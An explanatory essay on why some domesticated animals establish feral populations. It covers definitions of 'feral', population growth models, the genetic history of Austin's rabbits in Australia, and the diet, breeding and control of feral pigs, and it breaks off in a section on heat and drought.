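# Why some domesticated species establish feral populations and others fail

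## What counts as feral, and when a released group grows

A feral population is a free-living population that descends mainly from domesticated ancestors and breeds without deliberate human help. *The invasion ecology of mammals* (Clout and Russell, 2007) reports that horses, donkeys, cattle, sheep, goats, pigs, cats and dogs have each formed feral populations at more than 30 places around the world. Camels, chickens, pigeons and some crops have also formed them. Many other releases of the same species failed to establish a population.

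In 1760, people put horses, hogs and goats on Sable Island, a sandbar 36 km long off Nova Scotia, hoping to sell the surplus once the animals had multiplied. Only the horses survived, and roughly 420 lived there in 2024 (Gamborg, Palmer and colleagues, 2026, *What do we owe feral animals?*). Hogs and goats have overrun plenty of other islands, so the species alone cannot explain the result. The place and the way people release the animals also matter.

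### Domesticated, tame, stray, commensal, feral

A domesticated lineage has changed genetically over generations of breeding in human care, whereas taming changes only the individual. Ballard and Wilson (2019), in *The Australian dingo*, borrow an example from the geographer Jared Diamond, that Asian work elephants are tamed wild animals and do not form a genetically distinct captive stock. A work elephant that escapes is therefore a wild animal again, and escaped elephants would not form a feral population, however many there were.

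A stray is an individual that has left or lost its keeper. If strays breed and their descendants go on living free, those descendants are feral. A commensal animal, whatever its ancestry, uses food or shelter that people provide unintentionally, such as refuse or buildings. City pigeons are both commensal and feral, whereas house mice are commensal but were never domesticated.

Gamborg and colleagues classify animals by whether their lineage is domesticated and whether they depend on human care. Farm sheep are both domesticated and dependent, wolves are neither, and a caged tiger is only dependent. A mustang is feral because it is domesticated but does not depend on care. Small-animal vets may instead call any cat feral if it is not used to people, and may drop the label once the cat accepts them. Australians often apply the word to introduced wild species such as cane toads and red foxes.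 Neither of these usages depends on whether an animal has domesticated ancestors, so they don't help explain how domestication affects an animal's chances.

The boundaries are unclear in practice. *Going Wild in the City* (Göttert and Perry, 2023) describes a sequence in which owners first look after their animals, then manage them so poorly that they roam, and finally provide nothing. A herd can stay in the middle stage for decades.

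Researchers also disagree about what "domesticated" means. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a domestic population is one that cannot sustain itself outside an environment made by people. Outside that environment, it can exist only as "sink" populations, in which deaths exceed births. Under this definition, dogs and bedbugs count as domestic but horses and pigs do not, as Brookshire (2025) reported for *National Geographic*. *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use* (Kohl, 2025) objects that the same animal could then become domestic through a change of surroundings, without evolving. House cats, for example, depend on people in Europe but thrive as wild populations in Australia, where they found abundant prey and no competitors. Kohl prefers the older idea of domestication as genetic adaptation to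 human use.

Kohl's position seems clearly more useful for studying feral animals. If "domestic" means unable to persist without people, no domestic population can ever go feral, and the difference between pigs that thrive in the wild and hens that die out becomes only a matter of labels. Dependence on people is better treated as something to measure and explain.

### Fed cats, longhorns and Przewalski's horse

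*Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) counts unowned cats as feral even when people deliberately feed them, as when a volunteer fills bowls every evening for a colony behind a restaurant. Such cats are still highly self-reliant compared with pets and no longer serve the purpose people bred them for. The paper treats animals as feral when people have stopped trying to support their reproduction, and nobody chooses mates for these cats or rears their kittens. A feral colony is also self-sustaining if its own births keep up its numbers, but not if it lasts only because residents keep abandoning pets there.

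The word "feral" has to describe a population at a particular date rather than a breed for all time. Longhorn cattle are farm animals today, but they were once feral. After Spanish colonists brought cattle to the Americas, most of the animals went feral, and the herds stayed wild or very loosely managed until Texans rounded them up after the Civil War, according to UT Austin's *The Texas Longhorn Genome Decoded* (2013). McTavish (2013), in *New World cattle show ancestry from multiple independent domestication events*, puts this period at 80 to 200 generations of mostly natural selection and calls the herds "semi-feral".

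Przewalski's horse, a stocky horse of the Central Asian steppe, is the hardest of these cases because the facts are in dispute. It vanished from the wild in the twentieth century but survived in zoos, and Kazakhstan is now returning it to the steppe. Zhalmaganbetova (2026), in *First Przewalski's Horse Foals Born in Kazakhstan Named Botai and Tumar*, repeats the usual description of it as the last surviving wild horse. Genetic evidence from Botai, a settlement in northern Kazakhstan that shares its name with the first foal, conflicts with that description. The people of Botai lived almost entirely off horses about 5,500 years ago. Gaunitz and colleagues (2018), in *Ancient genomes revisit the ancestry of domestic and Przewalski's horses*, sequenced 42 ancient horses, 20 of them from Botai, and concluded that Przewalski's horses are feral descendants of the herds kept there. Modern domestic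 horses come from a different stock and carry only about 2.7% Botai-related ancestry.

Both sides accept that the Botai animals are genetically close to Przewalski's horse, but they disagree about whether the people of Botai bred horses or hunted them. Taylor and Barrón-Ortiz (2021), in *Rethinking the evidence for early horse domestication at Botai*, argue for hunting. The bones come mostly from adults of breeding age, with roughly equal numbers of males and females, whereas herders tend to slaughter young males and old females. Bone arrowheads lay with some of the remains. The most cited sign of riding was wear on one tooth, supposedly from a bit, so Taylor and Barrón-Ortiz examined teeth from Ice Age horses in North America, which nobody had bridled. Of 72 lower second premolars, 11 had natural enamel pitting that exposed the dentine.

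In *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding*, Anthony, Trautmann and Heyd (2026) argue the opposite. Five of 19 measurable premolars from Botai had worn facets of 3 to 6 mm, similar to those that rope bits produced in riding experiments. The Botai horses also carried a gene for spotted coats that is otherwise known only from domesticated horses. Anthony and colleagues also cite a published rebuttal of the hunting argument.

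The strongest evidence probably comes from ancient DNA, which Librado, Tressières and colleagues (2024) used in *Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 bce in Eurasia* to estimate the time between generations. In the line that led to modern domestic horses, it fell from about 7.4 years to about 3.5 when breeders took control. In 36 horses from Botai, they found a similar reduction but no mating between close kin. Heavy hunting of older animals might also lower the average age of parents, so this evidence is not conclusive. Together with the coat gene, though, it favours some human control of breeding, and Przewalski's horse is more likely feral than not. It is less clear how thoroughly its ancestors had been domesticated. Librado and colleagues suggest that husbandry at Botai was a response to dwindling herds over the settlement's last 140 to 240 years, a short period by the standards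 of cattle or sheep.

Zoo breeding in the twentieth century further complicated the ancestry of Przewalski's horses. Today's population descends from 11 pure founders, one domestic horse and one hybrid, according to *Characteristic of Przewalski horses population from Askania-Nova reserve based on genetic markers*. Whatever their ancestry, horses that keepers breed, transport and acclimatise are not currently living as a feral population.

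### Release, establishment, spread

Biologists divide invasions into stages that also fit domesticated animals. People first transport a group and release it or let it escape. The group establishes if it becomes self-sustaining, and spreads if it then extends its range. Clout and Russell count a mammal species as a successful invader if it has had a self-sustaining wild population in at least one place outside its natural range, even if people later exterminated that population. They exclude populations that died out on their own.

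"Failure" can mean several things. The group may die out, as hogs and goats did on Sable Island and llamas did in Australia around 1900. It may establish itself but not spread, because water, predators or unsuitable country confine it. A flock that has lasted a century on one small island has failed only in this sense, and establishing is harder than spreading. Or the animals may be present every year only because new ones keep escaping. Someone who sees free-roaming hens in a village each spring cannot tell by looking whether any hatched there.

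### A growth-rate model

What separates these outcomes is the growth rate, λ: next year's population divided by this year's. Above 1 the population grows, and below 1 it shrinks. A simple version counts only females, on the assumption that there are enough males to go round, and takes the count each year just before the young arrive. Let *s* be the share of adult females that survive to the next count, *f* the number of daughters each bears in a year, and *j* the share of those daughters that live to age one, when they begin to breed. Each female in this year's count contributes *s* of herself and *f × j* new breeders to the next, so

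λ = *s* + *f* × *j*

The values below are illustrative round numbers, not measurements from a particular herd. A ewe that bears one lamb a year has half a daughter on average, and a sow with one litter of six has three.

| Illustrative case | *s* | *f* | *j* | λ | 100 females after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, few predators | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 163 |
| Sheep, more predators | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 20 |
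| Pigs | 0.50 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 931 |
| Pigs, fewer young survive | 0.50 | 3 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 259 |

The sheep population grows slowly even in good conditions, so modest losses can make it decline. The fall in adult survival alone would bring λ to exactly 1.00, and the fall in lamb survival alone would bring it to 0.90. The pig population grows even though it loses half its adults every year.

A group breaks even when *j* equals (1 − *s*) ÷ *f*. For the sheep that is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, so at least 40% of lambs must reach age one. For the pigs it is 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 17%. If predators took four-fifths of all young, the sheep would eventually die out, while the pigs would still increase, but more slowly. Despite their larger litters, the pigs do worse in a year when no young survive. They shrink by half and the sheep by only a fifth, because adult sheep live longer.

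Escapes from farms can make a feral population look established even when its λ is below 1. Suppose 15 ewes escape from nearby farms every year and join the sheep with more predators, whose λ is 0.85. The population settles at 15 ÷ (1 − 0.85) = 100 ewes. If the farms mend their fences and the escapes stop, about 20 ewes are left after ten years.

The model treats all adults alike, ignores crowding, which pulls λ down towards 1 as a population fills its range, and assumes every year is the same. On Sable Island, the horses peaked at close to 600 in 2022, lost more than double the usual 12% in the winter of 2023, and numbered about 420 a year later. Such swings reduce long-term growth because each year's λ multiplies the population left by the year before. A herd whose λ alternates between 1.35 and 0.70 has an average λ of 1.025 but shrinks by 5.5% every two years, since 1.35 × 0.70 is 0.945.

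### Why small groups die out anyway

A λ above 1 describes an average, and a handful of animals may not get the average. The sheep in the first row of the table make this concrete. Suppose each ewe bears one lamb a year and all fates are independent. A year later a single ewe has left no females with probability 0.15 (she died, and no daughter lived), one with probability 0.65, and two with probability 0.20. Call *q* the probability that her line eventually dies out. It must satisfy

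*q* = 0.15 + 0.65*q* + 0.20*q*²

which has the solutions 1 and 0.75, and for a growing population the smaller one applies. So a ewe with favourable prospects on paper, in a place that suits her, still has a three-in-four chance of leaving no lasting line. With five ewes the chance that every line fails is 0.75⁵, or 0.24. With ten it is 0.06. The same calculation for the pigs at λ = 1.25 gives 0.54 for one sow and about 0.05 for five. Fast growth helps twice over, since it also shortens the time a group spends at dangerous numbers.

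The same reasoning applies to releases as to individual animals. If each release independently has a 0.8 probability of failing, the probability that all of them fail is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, for five releases and about 0.01 for twenty. A species can therefore look like a good colonist simply because people released it many times. Biologists call the number of releases and of animals released the introduction effort, or propagule pressure.

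Treating the releases as independent is a strong assumption. Twenty releases into a place where the population growth rate λ is below 1 will all fail. Repeated releases help when they differ in season, valley or weather, because one of them may then meet favourable conditions.

New Zealand's records of deliberate introductions fit this fairly well. Clout and Russell review a study of 14 hoofed species in which the 11 that succeeded had arrived in larger numbers than the three that failed. Success was likely above an apparent threshold of about six animals. By the sheep arithmetic above, four ewes and two rams would fail about a third of the time, which is roughly consistent with that threshold. Clout and Russell also review a study of 164 introductions of six kinds of mammal, including goats, sheep, cats and pigs, to 85 islands. Small populations were at the greatest risk of dying out at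 the start, and those that lasted 25 years were likely to last much longer. Larger releases may not have caused the success, because people may well release more animals of the kinds they expect to do well.

Small groups face two further problems: females may not find a mate, and the survivors may all be the same sex. If only a share *m* of females meets a male in the breeding season, λ becomes *s* + *m* × *f* × *j*. The example sheep population then stops growing once *m* falls below 0.8, and the pig population once it falls below about 0.67. A flock that stays together will seldom have this problem, but a few animals scattered over a large forest may. If each survivor is equally likely to be male or female, a group of three will be all one sex one time in four, and a group of six one time in 32. Ecologists call this weakening of growth at low density the Allee effect.

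The other is inbreeding. When relatives mate, their young more often inherit two copies of the same harmful allele (a version of a gene), and fewer of them survive or breed. By the standard formula, a population of *N* breeding animals loses about 1 ÷ 2*N* of its genetic variety per generation, which is 5% for ten animals. In the sheep example, growth stops if inbreeding lowers lamb survival from 0.5 to 0.4. Inbreeding acts slowly, so it matters little until a group has survived its first few winters. The Sable Island horses began with about 60 animals and have bred there for more than 50 generations, with some new stallions added in the early nineteenth century. Gamborg and colleagues report only modest inbreeding depression in them.

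### One lineage or several

Feral populations also differ in ancestry. Gering and colleagues use two terms that the plant scientist Jonathan Gressel introduced for crops. An endoferal population descends from a single domesticated lineage, such as one breed, while an exoferal population descends from a cross between domesticated lineages or between a domesticated lineage and wild relatives. Feral chickens that have mixed with red junglefowl, their wild ancestor, are exoferal, and so is Przewalski's horse if the Botai herds were domesticated. The two origins were about equally common among 23 plants that turned into weeds or invaders, but no one has made the same count for animals.

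Crossing with wild relatives can restore genetic variation that a small founding group lacks and bring back wild alleles that breeders had removed. It can also break up combinations of genes that worked well together, as studies of farmed and wild fish often find. If an exoferal population thrives, its wild ancestry may be the reason, in which case its success is weak evidence that domesticated animals can establish themselves without crossing.

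Ancestry is thus one possible reason some populations last and others fail. Most of the others act on a term of the growth equation. A broad diet keeps adults and young alive where a specialist would starve. Litter size sets *f*. Predators lower *s* and *j*, and antipredator behaviour (wariness, flight, hiding, grouping) reduces these losses. A climate like that of the species' existing range raises survival, as does food from people while it lasts. The number of founders has little effect on the average λ, but it determines how likely a group is to survive long enough to benefit from it. Breeding for human purposes may also have removed an ability that a favourable environment cannot replace. If hens no longer sit on their eggs, for example, *f* is zero even on an island without predators.

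## Rabbits in Australia before and after 1859

Settlers released both domestic and part-wild rabbits in Australia, which allows a comparison within one species. The first five rabbits reached Sydney in 1788 with the First Fleet, which founded the British colony. According to Australian Geographic's *Defining Moments in Australian History* (2023), they were probably silver greys, a breed reared in hutches in England, and the colonists never released them. Many more followed. Peacock and Abbott (2013), in *The role of quoll (Dasyurus) predation in the outcome of pre-1900 introductions*, collected nearly 300 records of rabbit imports, sales, transport and releases up to 1900, more than 90 of them from before 1859.

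Settlers described many of the early rabbits as tame, floppy-eared or fancy-coloured. These are traits of domestic stock, which was easier to obtain than wild rabbits and easier to manage on a ship. Most mainland releases died out or stayed local. Tasmania had feral rabbits by 1827, according to PestSmart's *The rabbit impact in Australia*, but they did not become a serious pest there until the 1860s.

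In 1859 Thomas Austin, who owned the Barwon Park estate in Victoria, asked his family in Somerset for rabbits to hunt. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) quotes a relative's memoir of how they were collected. Wild rabbits were scarce around the family's village, Baltonsborough, and Austin's relatives could get only six, which they took half-grown from nests and tamed. They added seven grey rabbits from villagers' hutches. Twenty-four rabbits landed in Melbourne on Christmas Day, so the original 13 had probably bred before or during the 80-day voyage. Popular accounts that describe Austin releasing 13 wild rabbits omit the seven domestic ones.

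Within three years, a newspaper reported "Austin rabbits" in the thousands. Growth from 24 to even 2,000 in that time requires a λ of about 4.4, far above the 1.25 of the example pigs. *Co-evolution of Rabbits and the Rabbit Haemorrhagic Disease Virus (RHDV) in Australia* (Iannella, 2018) reports that a doe can bear more than 15 young in a year. If each doe bears 15 young, half of them female, and half of all adults and young survive the year, λ is 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.5, or 4.25, which is close to the required rate. Rabbits went on to spread at about 100 km a year, the fastest rate recorded for an introduced mammal. In 50 years they covered an area 13 times the size of their native range in Spain and Portugal.

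### One shipment or many

Alves and colleagues used DNA to test the old belief that the invasion began at Barwon Park. They compared the exomes (the parts of the genome that code for proteins) of 187 rabbits: 62 from mainland Australia, two from Tasmania, five from New Zealand, 55 wild rabbits from Britain, 55 wild rabbits from France, and one from each of eight domestic breeds. Of the 62 mainland rabbits, 57 belonged to a single genetic group found across the continent. The other five came from the Sydney area.

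| Population | Rabbits sequenced | Ancestry | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of mainland Australia | 57 | Mixed wild British and domestic | Across the continent |
| Sydney | 4 | Mostly domestic | Local |
| Cattai National Park, 50 km from Sydney | 1 | Mostly wild British | Local |
| Tasmania | 2 | Largely domestic, part mainland Australian | Widespread from the 1860s |
| New Zealand | 5 | Wild British and domestic in varying shares, some mainland Australian | Widespread from the 1860s |

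Mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to young, indicated that the mainland rabbits descend from about five introduced females, with a credible range of three to five. This estimate covers the whole mainland sample, so Austin's shipment may have supplied fewer than five. Even so, genetic diversity in the main group is only 12.3% lower than in Britain, probably because the population grew so fast that it was small only briefly.

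The geographical pattern of genetic diversity also suggests that the rabbits spread from Barwon Park. When a few animals found each new population at the edge of a range, they carry only part of the genetic variety, so diversity should fall with distance from the starting point. Alves and colleagues sampled seven rabbits from each of four regions. The distance from Barwon Park to the nearest sampled rabbits ranged from 72 to 2,521 km across the regions. Diversity was highest in Victoria and New South Wales and lowest in Western Australia. Alleles missing from the British and domestic samples were also more common far from Barwon Park, as expected if rare alleles had become common by chance at the advancing edge.

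To find the English source, Alves and colleagues compared the main group with rabbits from 17 British counties. The closest matches were Hampshire, Dorset and Glamorgan, all fairly near Baltonsborough. They then looked at variants that each occurred in only one British rabbit, and found that rabbits caught nearer Baltonsborough shared more of these variants with Australian rabbits.

Iannella had instead inferred several independent introductions followed by regional spread, using a larger Australian sample of 413 rabbits from 18 populations. The rabbits fell into six genetic clusters, three broad and three confined to single sites. Each cluster had alleles that the others lacked, and genetic difference did not increase with distance across the continent. Alves and colleagues reply that the sample contained no European or domestic rabbits, so it could not show where the clusters came from.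 Rapid expansion from one source can also produce regional clusters, and including the separate Sydney population may have hidden the effect of distance.

Alves and colleagues have the better evidence on the rabbits' origin, because they sampled the possible source populations and found a match in England. But their 62 mainland rabbits leave large areas unsampled. Cooke and Munday, who reviewed both studies, expect that further sampling may find more local populations like those of Sydney and Cattai. David Peacock, a co-author of Iannella's study, also objected that other people were releasing rabbits at the same time as Austin, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How Two Dozen Rabbits Started an Ecological Invasion in Australia*.

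### The case for wild ancestry

Alves and colleagues argue that if changes to the land had set off the invasion, rabbits should have spread from several of the places where they already lived. Instead, one lineage took over nearly everywhere. Austin's is also the only mainland release for which they know of a record explicitly mentioning wild rabbits.

An estimated 30% or more of the 90 or so earlier importations led to releases, which makes at least 27 or so. If those 27 and Austin's had all been equally likely to start the invasion, the chance that it would come from Austin's, the only one with known wild stock, would be 1 in 28, or about 4%. This calculation somewhat overstates the case that wild ancestry mattered, because conditions for rabbits were improving, which favoured later releases, and people had more reason to record the origins of rabbits that became famous.

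Further evidence comes from Tasmania and New Zealand, where domestic rabbits lived for decades without becoming a serious pest before numbers soared in the 1860s. Austin supplied some of the rabbits released in New Zealand between 1864 and 1867. In Tasmania, the surveyor general James Calder remarked in 1869 that the rabbits had turned the grey of wild English ones as they multiplied. The New Zealand rabbits also have wild ancestry that seems to come from eastern England, so their success does not depend on a peculiarity of Austin's batch. A change in the land seems an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to make three very different places suitable at almost the same time.

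Wild ancestry could have helped Austin's rabbits in several ways. According to Cooke and Munday, domestic rabbits fear predators less and no longer burrow. Burrows protect rabbits from heat and predators. Francis Jiggins, one of Alves's co-authors, suggests in the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* that the earlier rabbits may have lacked the genetic variation to adapt to a dry climate. These explanations are plausible, but Alves and colleagues did not identify a gene or trait that gave Austin's rabbits their advantage.

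An older experiment suggests that upbringing matters too. Stodart and Myers (1964), in *A comparison of behaviour, reproduction, and mortality of wild and domestic rabbits*, released 39 adult domestic rabbits into enclosures and compared them with wild ones. The 23 that had grown up in enclosures bred successfully in competition with wild rabbits, but the 16 from cages did not survive. Some early releases may therefore have failed because the animals came straight from hutches. Upbringing cannot explain why Austin's rabbits did better, however, because his wild rabbits had been tamed and the rest came from hutches or were probably born on the way. An enclosure is also a poor test of how well domestic rabbits avoid predators in open country.

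### Other explanations for the spread

Graziers were making Australia more suitable for rabbits by opening up large areas of pasture, which supplied food, and by killing predators. Peacock and Abbott blame predators, especially quolls (carnivorous marsupials), for most of rabbits' early failures to establish on the mainland. Rabbits thrived on many islands, nearly all of which lacked such ground-hunting predators.

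Myers and Schneider (1964), in *Observations on reproduction, mortality, and behaviour in a small, free-living population*, found that predators killed about 70% of the young of some wild rabbits in one breeding season. In the growth equation, with the same illustrative values as before (half of adults survive, and each doe bears 7.5 daughters), that loss alone would still leave a λ of 2.75. If drought and disease also killed four-fifths of the young that predators missed, only 6% would reach age one, and λ would be 0.95. Without predators, 20% would survive, and λ would be 2.0. Predator control could therefore turn a slow decline into a doubling every year, whatever the rabbits' ancestry.

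Alves and colleagues accept that such changes may have made Australia vulnerable, but doubt that they triggered the invasion, because only one lineage spread. This inference assumes that the other populations were equally well placed to expand, but Sydney's rabbits had the forested Great Dividing Range to their west. Cooke and Munday note that descendants of Austin's rabbits took 40 to 50 years to reach the New South Wales coast because they did badly in the same cool, wet forests. Alves and colleagues point out that the mountains cannot have held back populations elsewhere, but a lineage spreading at 100 km a year would have left those populations little time to start spreading. A head start in good grazing country could therefore have produced much the same genetic pattern.

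People also carried the rabbits. Young rabbits leaving their home warren rarely travel more than 500 m, according to Iannella, which is hard to reconcile with a spread of 100 km a year. By 1867 rabbits were plentiful up to 60 km from Barwon Park, an average advance of less than 8 km a year. By 1871 they were at Donald, 270 km to the north, where two pastoralists had brought animals that Austin gave them. Cooke and Munday add that starving rabbits move considerable distances in droughts and that witnesses in several districts saw them advance like a wave, so transport explains only part of the spread. Austin's neighbours wanted his rabbits for sport, and wild ancestry may have helped the lineage partly by making it more attractive to hunters, who released it in more places.

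Rabbits had lived in Britain since the thirteenth century, yet Austin's relatives struggled to find six wild ones near their home. Rabbits from the same stock soon overran Victoria. Australian conditions must account for much of that difference, which is another reason not to attribute the rabbits' spread to ancestry alone.

### Mixed ancestry, Tasmania and Cattai

Seven of the 13 rabbits that left Somerset were domestic, and the main group in Australia today is genetically intermediate between domestic and wild British rabbits, which makes it a borderline case of a feral population. Domestic ancestry did not prevent the invasion. Crossing may even have helped, because the six young wild rabbits came from a few nests and could have been close relatives, and the domestic rabbits would have added genetic variety. Natural selection later acted against domestication alleles in introduced rabbits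 (Gross Hulth, 2024, *How the domestic rabbit became a marauding invader*).

Tasmania's rabbits became a pest although their ancestry is largely domestic, which seems to contradict the theory. Alves and colleagues argue that the first wild-type arrivals would have mated with the rabbits already living there, so that local genes became common as the population grew. Computer models of expanding populations produce this result. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes Tasmania a poor test, since a high share of domestic ancestry is consistent with the theory being right or wrong. The Tasmanian sample is also only two rabbits, too few to represent the whole island.

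The Cattai rabbit had the most wild British ancestry of any Australian rabbit in the sample, but its line did not spread. Alves and colleagues suggest that its ancestors may have arrived after descendants of Austin's rabbits had occupied the surrounding country. Nobody knows when the Cattai rabbit's ancestors were released. If they were released before Austin's rabbits reached the area, wild ancestry alone was not enough to start an invasion there.

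A better-documented case is that of Thomas Holt, a pastoralist who released 60 rabbits beside Cook's River in Sydney some time after 1860. In 1865 a newspaper described them as the English wild breed and put their number at several thousand. There is no sign that they set off an invasion from Sydney, so location seems to have mattered even for wild-type rabbits. Wild ancestry probably contributed to the spread from Barwon Park, but the evidence does not separate its effect from those of open pasture, fewer predators and help from people.

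### Establishing without spreading

The genetic evidence is mainly about how rabbits spread. It comes from rabbits whose ancestors survived, so it cannot show the ancestry of populations that died out. Peacock and Abbott's records include some of those failures but seldom give the type of rabbit. Iannella counts 223 documented introductions in the mid-1800s, of which historical articles reported at least 32 as successful. Nobody can calculate whether wild stock established more often than domestic stock without knowing how many of the 223 involved wild rabbits.

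Domestic rabbits established themselves in some places. Feral populations persisted in Tasmania for decades before wild-type rabbits arrived. Cooke found domestic chinchilla rabbits still living on Spilsby Island, off South Australia, forty years after their release. At Anlaby, on the South Australian mainland, a release in 1857–58 succeeded before Austin's rabbits had left England, but Cooke and Munday think those animals may have had some wild characteristics.

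In the clearest mainland example, a separate line of rabbits has persisted around Sydney even though Austin's lineage reached the New South Wales coast more than a century ago. All four rabbits that Alves and colleagues sequenced there carried the same mitochondrial type, which is closely related to the one in most domestic breeds.

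## Feral pigs: diet, litters and climate

Domestic pigs have both persisted and spread in the wild, whereas the mostly domestic rabbits around Sydney have persisted without spreading far. According to Texas A&M AgriLife Extension's *Feral Hog Population Growth, Density and Harvest in Texas* (2012), explorers and settlers brought pigs to what is now the United States in the 1500s and often let them forage loose, and those that escaped founded the first feral herds. Texas now has about 2 million feral pigs, roughly half the national total, and they live everywhere from its arid southwest to its eastern pine forests, according to the same service's *Feral Hogs in Texas* (2026).

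People helped pigs reach some of that range. Pigs occupied 18 US states in 1982 and 35 in 2016, and Texas Parks and Wildlife's *Ecology and Management of Wild Pigs* lists the transport of pigs for hunting as one of the leading causes. As with Thomas Austin's rabbits, the pigs' current range therefore overstates how fast they spread unaided. Diet and breeding matter more for explaining why the pigs survive after release, which transport can't explain.

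### What pigs eat

Pigs have a simple stomach and digest cellulose less efficiently than sheep or deer, so they need richer food than grass. According to *Assessing the utility of metabarcoding for diet analyses*, they prefer plant food high in protein, starch and sugar, such as acorns and other mast (the nuts and seeds that trees drop). When these foods run short, pigs switch to fungi, birds' eggs, amphibians, reptiles and small burrowing mammals. They also eat crops and sometimes kill newborn goats.

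Stomach contents show the same flexibility over a year. *Using multi-scale behavioral investigations to inform wild pig (Sus scrofa) population management* examined the stomachs of 88 wild pigs, 18 to 25 from each season. All the stomachs held plant material, which made up most of the contents. Blackberries and grapes appeared only in spring and summer. Mast (acorns, hickory nuts or mesquite pods) appeared in every season, but pigs ate less of it in spring than at other times. They ate fewer leafy plants in winter than in spring or autumn.

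Pigs eat other animals when these are easy to catch. *DNA metabarcoding reveals consumption of diverse community of amphibians* cites one study that found lizards in pigs' diets in December and January, when the lizards were probably sheltering in leaf litter, and another that found wild boar ate more ducks during the moult. Introduced pigs' diets also contain a higher share of animal matter and fungi than those of wild boar in their native range. In winter, when little is growing above ground, pigs can dig with their snouts for food that most grazing animals cannot reach.

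Refuse seems to matter little. *Wild inside*, a study of urban and rural wild boar, found possible human food, such as bread, sausage or apples, in only 16 of 247 stomachs. But it counted maize as natural food, and some stomachs held a great deal of it, so the figure understates how much the animals gained from farming. Wild boar aren't feral pigs, but the result suggests that the species can live beside a city without depending on its refuse.

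### Litters and survival

In Texas A&M's 2012 review of 21 studies from the southeastern United States, sows on average matured at 8 months (range 5 to 14), had 1.5 litters a year and bore 5.64 piglets per litter. If half the piglets are female, each sow bears about 4.2 daughters a year, compared with three for the example pigs in the growth-rate model.

Many piglets die young. Chinn, Kilgo and colleagues (2021), in *Influence of intrinsic and extrinsic attributes on neonate survival*, followed newborns at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where coyotes and bobcats are plentiful. They fitted pregnant sows with transmitters that signalled a birth, waited a day or two, and caught the piglets at the nest. They tracked some piglets with ear-tag transmitters and identified others on camera by their markings. Of 50 piglets, 22 (44%) were alive at six weeks. More than half of the deaths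 came within ten days of birth. Estimated survival ranged from 17% to 82% across litters.

The 44% survival rate excludes litters that sows abandoned after the researchers handled them. If some of those sows would have abandoned their litters anyway, natural survival is lower. Tagged and untagged piglets did not differ significantly in survival, but the researchers had disturbed both groups.

Even so, pig populations can withstand such losses. If half the adults survive each year, as in the earlier example, a population with 4.2 daughters per sow stays stable when about 12% of them reach age one. With 44% alive at six weeks, only a little over a quarter of those survivors need to last the rest of the year. An earlier tagging study at the same site found about 94% survival for piglets over 3 kg, or roughly six weeks old. This calculation also leaves out sows that breed before their first birthday.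 One Savannah River sow gave birth three times in 14 months, though nobody knows how common that is.

Mellish, Sumrall and colleagues (2014), in *Simulating Potential Population Growth of Wild Pig, Sus scrofa, in Texas*, combined published figures on reproduction and survival in a computer model. In their average run, the population grew from 1.8 million pigs to about 9.1 million in five years, or about 38% a year (λ ≈ 1.38). Litters per sow and the number of piglets that joined the population explained most of the difference between runs, and adult survival explained very little. That ranking depends partly on how widely the modellers let each input vary. The model also left out crowding, so it describes a population with room to grow.

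### How much removal stops growth

Attempts to control feral pigs also show how much loss a population can withstand. If people remove a share *h* of the population each year, and the rest breed and survive as before, growth stops when λ × (1 − *h*) = 1, where λ is the factor by which the population would multiply each year without removal. The share they must remove to stop growth is therefore 1 − 1 ÷ λ.

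| λ without removal | Basis | Yearly removal that stops growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | Texas A&M's 2012 model with no harvest | 22% |
| 1.38 | Mellish and colleagues' model | 27% |
| 1.70 | Texas trend, with hunting losses added back | 41% |
| 2.94 | Needed to justify a 66% removal rate | 66% |

The last row is included because of a widely repeated claim. Texas A&M AgriLife Extension concluded in 2012 that people must remove 66% of the state's pigs every year to hold the population steady. In its model, the population grows by 28% a year without hunting and still grows by 12% when 41% of the pigs are removed. But if the population grows by 28% a year, removing 41% should shrink it by about a quarter. The two growth rates are consistent only if the surviving pigs breed or survive far better after a cull, and the publication does not describe such an effect.

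For the survivors to reach a λ of 2.94 with 4.2 daughters per sow, about 46% of daughters would have to live to age one, even if no adult died. At Savannah River, only 44% of piglets lived to six weeks. Breeding in the first year would make up some of the shortfall, but the 66% figure looks too high for a closed population.

The third row is probably a better guide to Texas. Hunters and trappers killed an estimated 29% of the pigs in 2010, while harvest records from the preceding years suggested the population was growing by about 21% a year. If the pigs they killed would otherwise have lived, the survivors were multiplying by 1.21 ÷ 0.71, or 1.70, a year. The estimate is rough because harvests also rise when people hunt more.

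Other models are closer to the lower rates. In *How climate change and wildlife management affect population structure in wild boars*, removing 30% of every age class stops population growth in good conditions. Hunters who shot only adult sows would have to kill all of them, because younger females also breed. *Too many wild boar?* starts from a growth rate (λ) of about 1.5 and finds that numbers begin to fall when hunters cull between 20% and 40% of the population.

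Older studies cited in *Framework for assessing vertebrate invasive species damage* put the necessary death rate at 60 to 80%. Immigration may explain part of the disagreement. In *Potential effects of incorporating fertility control into typical culling regimes*, Pepin, Davis and colleagues (2017) simulated yearly culls of 20 to 60%. Closed populations fell by 50 to 100% within four years, but when pigs could move in from surrounding land, even the heaviest cull cut numbers by no more than half.

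Field programmes have also struggled to keep pig numbers down. *African swine fever in wild boar* describes an Australian helicopter cull that removed up to 80% of the pigs, followed by a 77% recovery within a year. If this means numbers returned to 77% of their original level, they almost quadrupled, which births alone could hardly achieve. In Hawaiian national parks, hunters with dogs removed all or nearly all the pigs from most control zones, but pigs soon returned to unfenced areas.

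An isolated new population is easier to remove. In Fulton County, Illinois, control teams killed 313 pigs between January 2012 and April 2014, and the last three by January 2016. *Factors and costs associated with removal of a newly established population* reports an effort of 6.8 hours per pig for the first 99% and 122.8 for the rest. A few pigs in a large area are evidently hard to find, which gives a small founding group some protection from people.

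### Heat, cold and drought

Pigs sweat very little, so in hot weather they depend on shade and wallowing. Wet mud cools the skin as the water evaporates. This works in a humid forest or along a creek, but in dry country it means pigs must stay near water.

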